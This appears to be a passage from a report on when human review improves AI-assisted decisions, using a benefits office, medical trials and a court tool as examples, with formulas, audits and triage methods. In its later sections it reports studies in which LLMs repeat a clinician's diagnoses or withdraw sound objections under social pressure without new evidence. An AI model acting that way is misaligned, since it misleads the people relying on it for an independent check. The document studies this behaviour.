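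Field trials avoid some of these problems. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real medical practice, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the help of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. This helps balance the laboratory results, but a comparison of the notes as a whole would not reveal whether a few doctors had each accepted one wrong suggestion.

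## When does a human reviewer improve the outcome?

Human review makes decisions more accurate if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. This gets harder as the tool improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers she could wrongly change. In experiments, people with AI advice usually do better than people without it, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

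### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the benefits officer's tool recommends granting or refusing each claim, and every claim has a right answer. Three numbers then determine how accurate the final decisions are:

- a is the tool's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right;
- c is the share of its wrong recommendations that the officer corrects;
- f is the share of its right recommendations that she wrongly overturns.

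A final decision is right if the tool was right and the officer left its answer alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of all claims. It is also right if the tool was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − a)c of them. The accuracy of the two together is therefore:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

If a tool is correct in a fraction a of cases, and the officer reviewing it corrects a fraction c of its wrong outputs but wrongly changes a fraction f of its correct ones, review changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − af. Review therefore helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, meaning that the officer corrects more errors than they introduce.

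| a | c | f | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 claims | Mistakes introduced per 1,000 claims | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 40 | 18 | 0.922 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 | 45 | 0.895 |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 8 | about 20 | 0.968 |

With a tool that is right 90% of the time, an officer who corrects 40% of its mistakes and overturns 2% of its right answers raises accuracy to 92.2%. If she overturns 5% of the right answers instead, accuracy falls to 89.5%, although she catches just as many mistakes. In the last row, the tool is better and the officer corrects and overturns its answers at the same rates as in the first row, but her review now lowers accuracy.

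The condition is equivalent to c/f > a/(1 − a). At 90% accuracy, the officer has to be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 98%, she has to be more than 49 times as likely. If she still catches 40% of the mistakes at 98% accuracy, her review improves the outcome only if she overturns fewer than about one in 120 right recommendations.

General scepticism does not help her reach that ratio. If she overrides at random, c equals f, and she lowers the accuracy of any tool that is right more than half the time. A high catch rate is also weak evidence by itself that she improves the outcome. Suppose she ignores the recommendations and decides 85% of claims correctly, whether or not the tool was right. She then corrects 85% of the tool's mistakes but also overturns 15% of its right answers, so the final accuracy is 85%.

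The formula treats c and f as fixed, but they probably are not. The mistakes that a better tool still makes may be harder to spot, so c could fall as a rises. The formula also needs adjusting for decisions with more than two possible answers, because an officer who notices that the tool has calculated the wrong amount of benefit can replace it with another wrong amount.

### When less accurate decisions do less harm

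Counting mistakes gives them all equal weight. A wrong refusal can leave the warehouse worker unable to pay her rent, whereas a wrong grant mostly costs the office money. The office might, for example, judge a wrong refusal five times as harmful as a wrong grant.

With the tool that is 98% accurate, the officer corrects 8 mistakes and introduces about 20 per 1,000 claims. If the 8 are all wrong refusals and the 20 are all wrong grants, she prevents 40 units of harm and adds 20. Her review is then worthwhile even though accuracy falls from 98% to 96.8%. The same would be true whenever a wrong refusal was more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrong grant.

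The result depends on whether the reviewer's mistakes are wrong grants or wrong refusals. If half of her 20 mistakes are wrong refusals, she adds 60 units of harm while preventing 40. The office therefore has to count the refusals that officers change to grants separately from the grants they change to refusals.

The office cannot learn from data that the right weight is five. A wrong grant can also hurt the claimant, for instance if the office discovers the error a year later and demands back money she has already spent. Somebody with the authority to set the weights should do so openly, before trial results show which weights would favour the tool.

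### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the benefits officer does.

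People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between experiments with different scales. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the review used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds and people using it were wrong about only 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes.

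Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI that does it. This fits the arithmetic, because the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones keeps c high and f low.

Most of the systems in that review were older than today's LLMs. The same team's newer synthesis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI only. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall therefore remains with generative AI. It has not clearly grown, because the margins of error of the old and new figures overlap. This result does not bear out the improvement that the earlier review's studies from 2022 and 2023 gave some reason to expect. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that those studies alone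 showed no overall gain or loss.

The newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 review found that they made no significant difference. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments. AI agents searched for and selected the papers for *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its comparison with AI alone uses 171 of the 1,955 results, and some of the results measure speed or creative quality.

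"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because researchers identify the better performer after the experiment, when a high score may be partly luck, while an office has to choose in advance. A negative average therefore doesn't mean the benefits office should remove its officers, but it does mean the office should show that their review improves the outcome.

### Doctors, LLMs and both together

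The most direct comparisons come from medicine. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors, and giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their scores. Newer models have done better still.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published in *Science*. In one real emergency case, the model used the patient's records to suggest that lupus, an autoimmune disease, might explain the condition, which proved correct. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. There were 76 such cases, so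 the difference is about nine patients.

Microsoft published a larger study in Science in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced this test, which imitates how doctors refine their ideas step by step instead of starting with a complete file. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36.1%. In 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% and the physicians in 46.8%.

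According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle cases as difficult as the journal's. Most of the advantage came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases, and agent coordination added only about four points.

These results are strong evidence that an LLM can diagnose written cases more accurately than a generalist. They don't show what would happen if the generalist reviewed the LLM's diagnosis, because no physician in Microsoft's comparison did so. At 83.2% accuracy, the formula requires a reviewer to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a right one to a wrong one. A physician who finds the answer in only 36% of such cases might still meet that requirement, because checking a proposed diagnosis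 can be easier than finding one, for example if it conflicts with a test result. After spotting an error, the physician would still need to find the right diagnosis or ask somebody who could.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The most extensive field evidence comes from AI Consult, an LLM tool used in the clinics of Penda Health, a primary care network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship, treat most patients there. AI Consult reverses the roles in the formula, making the LLM the reviewer. The clinician writes notes and a plan, the LLM comments on them, and the clinician decides whether to change anything.

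In the first version of the tool, clinicians clicked a button to ask for comments. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations from 2024. The LLM gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and clinicians at least partly followed it in 67 (58%). They acted on only 22% of the useful advice, so they were more likely to follow potentially harmful advice than useful advice.

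The comparison probably makes the clinicians look worse than they were. When the researchers rechecked the outputs that physicians had rated most dangerous, many were judgement calls. Most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen, and a clinician who followed that advice was continuing with their own plan. Useful advice was also much more common than harmful advice, so clinicians still reduced a risk in 118 consultations. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

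Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but may leave their plan as it is. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which group each belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

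The reductions were much smaller in the tool's first month, at 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and told each one how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the other group. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

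A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients benefited. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned trip to emergency care. The rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. For instance, one clinic treated 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% of the others.

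The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. It did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28%. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool this time. The clinics' experience suggests that good advice can improve professionals' records without necessarily improving patients' results, and that professionals ignore much of the advice unless somebody encourages them to use it.

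### What accuracy figures leave out

Unlike the record in a diagnostic test case, which everyone accepts, the benefits file may contain a dispute. If the warehouse worker says she told her manager that the night shifts were making her ill, and the manager denies it, neither the officer nor the tool can settle this by rereading the emails. But the officer can telephone them both. A test that gives the reviewer only the written file cannot measure what such calls contribute, so it may underestimate c.

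Experts may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians independently rated some of the same visits. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall comparison can still be informative, because the same raters judged both groups of clinicians, but a single rating can't establish whether a particular patient's treatment contained an error. Assessors may likewise disagree about whether an officer had "good cause" to overturn a recommendation. If the officer overturns a strict recommendation to refuse, a lenient assessor adds the case to c and a strict one adds it to f.

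Tests also tend to resemble the cases for which developers built the tool. Suppose parliament changes the rule on resignations, and the tool's accuracy on claims under the new rule drops from 98% to 70%. An officer who still corrects 40% of its mistakes and overturns 2% of its right answers would raise accuracy on those claims to 80.6%. On ordinary claims, she would still lower it from 98% to 96.8%. Her review would improve overall accuracy if more than about one claim in ten came under the new rule. Review can therefore protect against errors on unfamiliar cases, but it may not. *Confirmation bias* cites research from 2021 in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data.

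Errors that the person and the tool share are the hardest to catch. Suppose the officer alone would decide 85% of all claims correctly. If her mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, she would also be right in 85% of the claims it gets wrong. But both may have learned from the same past decisions, or both may misread the same ambiguous letter. If she would also misjudge half of the claims the tool gets wrong, she can correct at most the other half by her own judgement. A second officer with the same training might not catch many more, but a claimant could point out the misreading because she has information that neither the officer nor the tool had.

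### What carries over to benefits and courts

The arithmetic applies to any decision with a right answer that somebody can check, such as whether the worker has twelve months of contributions or whether the file contains a doctor's note. For these decisions, a benefits office with an accurate tool should not assume that an officer's review improves the result.

The effect sizes do not apply to benefits officers, because they differ from clinical officers in Nairobi and people classifying birds in skill, workload and what they can find out for themselves. The more general finding, that people add most when they are better at the task than the tool, probably does apply. For example, an experienced officer may be well placed to correct a tool's assessment of an unusual resignation but not its addition.

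Researchers can check whether a precedent cited by a court's tool exists and whether the tool describes it correctly, but nobody can score the tool in the same way on whether a witness was honest or a sentence was just. On those questions, the formula has no value for *a*, and accuracy isn't the only reason to have a human judge.

Where the law requires a person to decide, it matters less that a tool does better alone, because the office cannot leave the decision to the tool. The office then needs to compare officers who use the tool with officers who don't. People with AI usually do better than people without it.

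The catch rate c is hard to measure when the tool is very accurate. If the office checks 500 claims and the tool is right 98% of the time, the sample will contain about ten mistakes. An officer who corrected four of them would have a measured catch rate of 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

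## Which working arrangements make human review effective?

Human review tends to work better when the reviewer can quickly check the tool's output against the documents, and when someone measures how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewer catches. Some of the better evidence on LLM tools supports providing links to source passages. Researchers have tested organisational measures such as caseload limits much less, but these may matter just as much, since an officer with eight minutes per claim has little time to use even a well-designed screen.

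### Deciding before seeing the advice

The benefits office could hide the tool's recommendation until the officer has read the file and recorded "grant" or "refuse" with a short reason. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing tasks so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. It should make her less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, because she already has a view to compare it with.

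*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research in which forcing measures reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Whether reviewers decide before or after seeing an LLM's answer may matter less than one would expect. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a custom GPT system that also wrote a comparison of its opinion with the clinician's. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that the 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not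 statistically significant. These averages do not show how often each order led clinicians to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the dermatology study, some doctors gave up right answers even after deciding first.

The main drawback is time, because the officer has to work through the file before the tool can help her decide. People also dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that most reduced over-reliance often felt frustrating or cumbersome. An officer in a hurry could type "refuse" in every case just to reveal the recommendation. An officer could also become attached to her first answer and reject a good correction. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions the danger that doctors stop paying attention to frequent alerts.

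### Links to the source instead of persuasive explanations

If the tool's draft states that the warehouse worker never complained about night shifts, the officer needs a quick way to check. A link from each statement to the relevant passage would give her one. A paragraph explaining why the tool recommends refusal may make the recommendation more convincing without helping her check it.

*AI Watchdog* describes five earlier experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which people relied less on wrong LLM answers when those answers listed sources.

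*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The tool includes links and handles requests for default judgment from companies that buy debts and sue people who then fail to respond. An LLM extracts quotes and tables from the case file, and software confirms that they appear there. The LLM then uses the confirmed passages to recommend a finding on whether the request meets each legal requirement.

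In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average in judging the requirements, and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. The experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it does not show how much the links contributed.

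Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the original text cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The benefits office might therefore do better to highlight passages in the file than to summarise it.

Links cost money to build, especially when files contain scanned letters, and they prevent mistakes only if officers open them. They also cannot point to a document that the tool left out. The court tool partly solves this by working through a fixed list of requirements and flagging any for which it finds too little evidence. A benefits office could make a similar list for resignations, including health, working hours and the employer's conduct, but no list can cover every good cause for resigning. A link can also lead to a real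 passage that does not support the conclusion, and some doctors in the dermatology study failed to notice when this happened.

### Showing how uncertain the tool is

The tool could display a confidence score, or warn the officer that the doctor's note may not cover the month the worker resigned. Otherwise its weakest answers look as polished as its best. A warning about a specific fact is probably more useful than a percentage, because the officer also learns where to look.

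*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that uncertainty expressed in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", can make people rely less on an LLM's answers. This helps only if the tool expresses uncertainty about answers that are likely to be wrong. If it hedges on every answer, the reviewer will waste time checking sound recommendations or learn to ignore the warnings.

Models vary a good deal in how informative their confidence is. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on hospital records and found that some Gemini models gave 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Depending on the system, a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 56% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident mistakes are therefore common enough that the officer should not treat a high score as a reason to skip reading the file.

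### Arguments for both outcomes

The tool could set out the evidence for and against good cause instead of recommending refusal, and leave the conclusion to the officer. This approach, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls "evaluative AI", addresses the problem that an officer who starts from a one-sided draft may never look for evidence for the other side.

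The evidence is mostly indirect. The paper on forcing functions for execution plans cites an earlier experiment in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an LLM's answer. Neither finding shows that benefits officers would make better decisions after reading two competing arguments.

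Two arguments take longer to read than one. An LLM can also write a plausible case for almost anything, so a hopeless claim and a strong one may both look evenly balanced. The officer would be safer with two lists of linked evidence than with two essays. But if the tool missed the doctor's note, the note would appear in neither list.

### Using the model to check a finished draft

In this arrangement, the officer reads the file, decides and writes her reasons without the tool. The tool then compares her draft with the file and might flag, for instance, that she has not mentioned the doctor's note. This catches oversights and lets her keep practising her judgement. The clinics in Nairobi work in much the same way, and clinicians there made fewer diagnostic errors with their tool.

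The office gives up most of the time savings it hoped for in reading and drafting. It also has to keep false alarms rare, or officers will dismiss every alarm.

A model that receives the officer's answer may just repeat it. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues. Despite instructions to reason independently, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it responded after the clinician, compared with 3% when it responded first. The office should therefore have the model list the important facts in the file before it receives the officer's draft.

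A model may also withdraw a good objection when someone disagrees. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had LLMs act as an auditor estimating items in a fictional manufacturer's accounts, such as how much customers would fail to pay. Other characters told them that an estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. The models changed their estimates when their boss, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm objected, but in most of the 12 model settings they did not when the client's finance chief did.

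The benefits officer is more like the colleague than the client. If she replies that the doctor's note is irrelevant, the tool might drop its objection even though she gave no reason. Wang recommends allowing revisions only in response to new evidence. The office could also keep the original objection in the record, so a supervisor can see it even if the tool withdraws it.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

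Officers could spend longer on selected claims instead of giving every file the same eight minutes. The office might select claims where the tool is uncertain or a mistake would do serious harm. This helps only if the selection finds the claims that need closer review. *The Checking Problem* (2026) uses the term "verification burden" for the share of output that a person still has to inspect. It also notes that without confidence scores, a reviewer has nothing to sort by.

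READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a method for measuring how much review a tool needs. Chatrath and colleagues, mostly at the company Scale AI, tried it on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage. The researchers used half the questions to choose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would review the verdict, then tested it on the other half.

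The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

s × p + (1 − s) × h

Here s is the share of verdicts accepted without review, p is the share of those accepted verdicts that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Without any review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. About 84% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 would have issued without review were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

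For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 85.6%. This is well above the 76% target because the method requires a cautious statistical estimate, rather than the average, to reach it. The gap between the two models depends partly on which thresholds their scores allow, so it might differ at another target.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed in that calculation that clinicians would get 90% of the cases they reviewed right, but no clinicians actually reviewed them. They also calculated that, to meet the target, reviewers would need to get about 81% right in the arrangement with GPT-5.4 and 68% in the one with Sonnet 5. Real reviewers would receive the cases with the lowest confidence, which may be the hardest, and might see a wrong verdict before they start. A benefits office would have to measure how often its own officers are right on the cases it sends them.

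Good reviewers cannot make up for a poor selection of cases. GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate models, but its threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to review. It failed the test and would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen too few of its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence scores, which left the researchers so few thresholds to choose from that it passed only when every case was reviewed.

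A threshold can also stop working after a change to the tool. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, the same threshold flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs depending on the configuration, although problems in extracting the scores may have affected the result. An office that updates its model would need to choose the threshold again, because the old one could give reviewers far too many outputs to check or almost none.

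Some triggers for human review depend on the draft's content rather than the model's confidence. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system for medication instructions that requires human review if the text contradicts the prescribed dose or omits a safety warning. Jerry and colleagues have not yet tested their design with users. The benefits tool could similarly require a closer review if the draft says there is no medical evidence but the file index lists a doctor's note.

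Any method of selecting cases for close review will leave some mistakes among the rest. Refusals that nobody considers also raise the problem of solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The benefits office can avoid that second problem by having an officer consider every refusal and using the selection only to decide which ones get a long review.

### Choosing which questions need a person

An office can also divide a single case between the tool and the officer. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical rule for this, called optimal dispatching. The rule is meant to keep experts from needlessly assessing parts of a case that the tool already handles well.

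The office divides the decision into a fixed list of factors, such as months of contributions, medical evidence and the employer's conduct. The LLM scores every factor in every case. The office then uses past cases that people also scored to estimate each factor's residual uncertainty, which is the variation in human scores that the LLM's scores do not predict. It also estimates each factor's predictive relevance, which is how strongly that unpredicted variation affects the outcome.

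In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about one factor is:

value = relevance² × residual uncertainty

Relevance is a regression coefficient, and the rule squares it because the model measures error in squared units. The following figures are invented.

| Factor | Relevance | Residual uncertainty | Value of asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of contributions | 4 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
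| Medical evidence | 3 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Employer's conduct | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Tone of the resignation letter | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the officer has time to review two factors, the rule assigns her the medical evidence and the employer's conduct. Contributions affect the outcome more than either, but the tool already counts them reliably. The tool is worst at assessing the letter's tone, which hardly affects the result. When factors overlap, the full method compares combinations of factors instead of adding up their individual values.

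The size of the disagreement between the tool and people is a poor guide to how useful the tool is. If the tool always scored medical evidence one point too high, the office could subtract the point without asking anyone. A tool that gave every doctor's note the same score would be much less useful, even if its average score were right.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, splitting the assessment of each paper into ten aspects such as originality and clarity. They tried to predict the average score from the human reviewers, on a scale of 1 to 10. Predictions from GPT-5-mini's assessments alone were off by about 0.70 points. Adding human assessments of three aspects (strength of the evidence, originality and significance) reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human assessments of all ten. Asking people about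 the aspects with the largest expected disagreement gave clearly worse predictions.

The researchers used an LLM to extract human assessments of three aspects from existing reviews instead of asking people to assess them, so the results are probably optimistic. The test also measured agreement with past scores rather than the quality of decisions. A benefits office that trained the rule on its old decisions would likewise learn what mattered to its officers, including any prejudices. The office would need many past cases with human scores for each factor. Tan and colleagues do not claim that the rule saves time, since a reviewer may have to read the whole document anyway.

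The rule never selected ethics because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it, so its human scores barely varied. For the same reason, the rule could overlook domestic violence as a cause of resignation if a benefits office used it. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which factors people will always assess, such as legal compliance and safety. They also recommend that people fully review a random share of cases and give their own assessment before seeing the LLM's reasoning.

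### Enough time and the freedom to disagree

If a caseload limit cut the officer's daily reviews from sixty recommendations to thirty, she would have sixteen minutes for each, enough to open more of the documents. According to Worledge and colleagues, court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment and have to check more than a dozen requirements in files of about 55 pages. The researchers' assistants needed 14.1 minutes on average.

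An audit of 92 requests found that the court had granted all of them, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. Lack of time is a likely reason, but the assistants also had detailed guidelines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time.

Giving reviewers more time requires more staff or causes delays. The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and spending ten more minutes on each would take about 5,000 hours, roughly three full-time jobs. If the benefits office halved officers' caseloads without hiring anyone, claimants would wait longer for their money. A caseload limit also won't improve review if managers fill the freed time with other work, or if officers use it to polish letters instead of reading files.

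The officer has protected authority to disagree when she can override a recommendation without extra paperwork, an automatic investigation or a worse performance review. This protection helps when she has noticed a mistake but is afraid to correct it. The best evidence comes from failures in cases that did not involve an LLM, such as the Polish employment offices where some managers discouraged overrides.

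Protecting officers who override the tool makes decisions somewhat less consistent, and some officers may act on prejudice. The office should therefore still hold officers responsible for accuracy. *Check the box!* cites an older flight-simulator study in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. A written policy that allows disagreement won't protect officers if a local manager asks about every override at the weekly meeting.

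### Training on the tool's own mistakes

The benefits officer would learn more from practising on real outputs, including summaries that omitted a medical note and drafts that overlooked an exception, than from general warnings about AI, which do not show where her tool goes wrong. Such practice addresses the problem that people check the wrong things. In *The Checking Problem*, one model scored 92.7% across a set of office tasks but only 31.9% on reconciling accounts, so a user who knew only the overall figure would trust the model far too much on that task.

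The evidence on training is mixed. *Check the box!* cites flight-simulator research in which people taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than people who were not. But the trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when the advice contained planted errors. Neither study tested training on a particular tool's known mistakes.

Such training takes officers away from claims, and the office has to update it whenever the provider changes the model. Officers who see too many mistakes in training may also start to reject sound recommendations. Trainers should therefore include plenty of correct outputs in the exercises and tell officers about both kinds of error, accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a sound one.

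### A second reviewer

The benefits office could have a second officer review every refusal, in case the first is tired, prejudiced or wrong. In the older flight-simulator research, however, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also doubts that two people are enough to improve accuracy by pooling their judgement, and would add a third if accuracy is the aim.

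The rule for combining their views matters as well. Suppose the tool is right in 98% of claims, and each reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 2% of its right recommendations. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, the results per 1,000 claims are:

| Who can overturn a recommendation | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 20 |
| Either of two reviewers | 13 | 39 |
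| Two reviewers, if both agree | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| A majority of three | 7 | 1 |

Giving either reviewer the power to overturn catches the most mistakes but introduces even more. A majority of three does much better overall but takes three times as much staff time as a single reviewer. These figures overstate the benefit of larger groups, because colleagues with the same training who read the same summary will often make the same mistake. At a minimum, the second reviewer should start from the documents and should not see the first reviewer's answer. An officer who knows she is contradicting an experienced colleague may also feel intimidated and give way.

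### Planted cases and random audits

Planting cases with known errors gives an office enough mistakes to measure how many its officers catch. The office could take past claims, remove the doctor's note from some of the summaries and mix these claims into the officers' normal work. If officers caught 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 30% and 50%. The trial in Pakistan shows that planted errors can reveal over-reliance even among people trained to avoid it.

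Two planted cases a day would take each officer about a quarter of an hour at the present pace. The office also has to stop any letter about a planted case from reaching a real claimant. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, the results will overstate how well officers catch real mistakes. Officers may also recognise planted cases or warn each other about them.

Random audits check finished decisions for real mistakes, including decisions where the officer agreed with the tool. An auditor decides the claim from the documents, without seeing the recommendation, then compares the result with the original decision. In Los Angeles, an audit of 188 default judgments found that 4% should not have been granted, 10% awarded too much and 32% needed corrections before being granted. Reviewing only the cases that the court rejected would have missed these errors.

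Good audits take a long time. Three assistants independently checked each of those cases. Each check took about 14 minutes, and the whole audit took about 130 hours. The assistants did not always agree, so the researchers used the majority's answer. An audit also comes after the decision, so it helps the claimants in the sample only if the office reopens their cases and pays what it owes.

### What a low override rate can hide

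Offices often track how frequently staff override the tool, because the figure is cheap to collect. But it combines how often the tool is wrong with how often officers correct it and how often they overturn good advice. These three invented offices all override 2% of recommendations:

| | Tool's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
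| Office A | 98% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Office B | 90% | 15% | 0.55% | 91.0% |
| Office C | 98% | 2% | 2% | 96.1% |

Office A has a good tool and excellent reviewers. Office B has a poor tool, but its override rate is low because its officers miss most of the mistakes. Office C's tool is as good as Office A's, but its officers override at random and make the decisions worse. A manager who saw only the 2% override rate could not tell these offices apart. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that appropriate reliance means both following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so an office has to measure both.

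The benefits office can do this only if it knows what the officer thought before she saw the recommendations and, from planted cases or audits, which recommendations were right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, recorded each participant's unaided estimate first. The researchers could then count how often someone started with the right answer, saw a wrong one from the AI and ended up wrong. The office could do the same for a random sample of claims without slowing down every decision.

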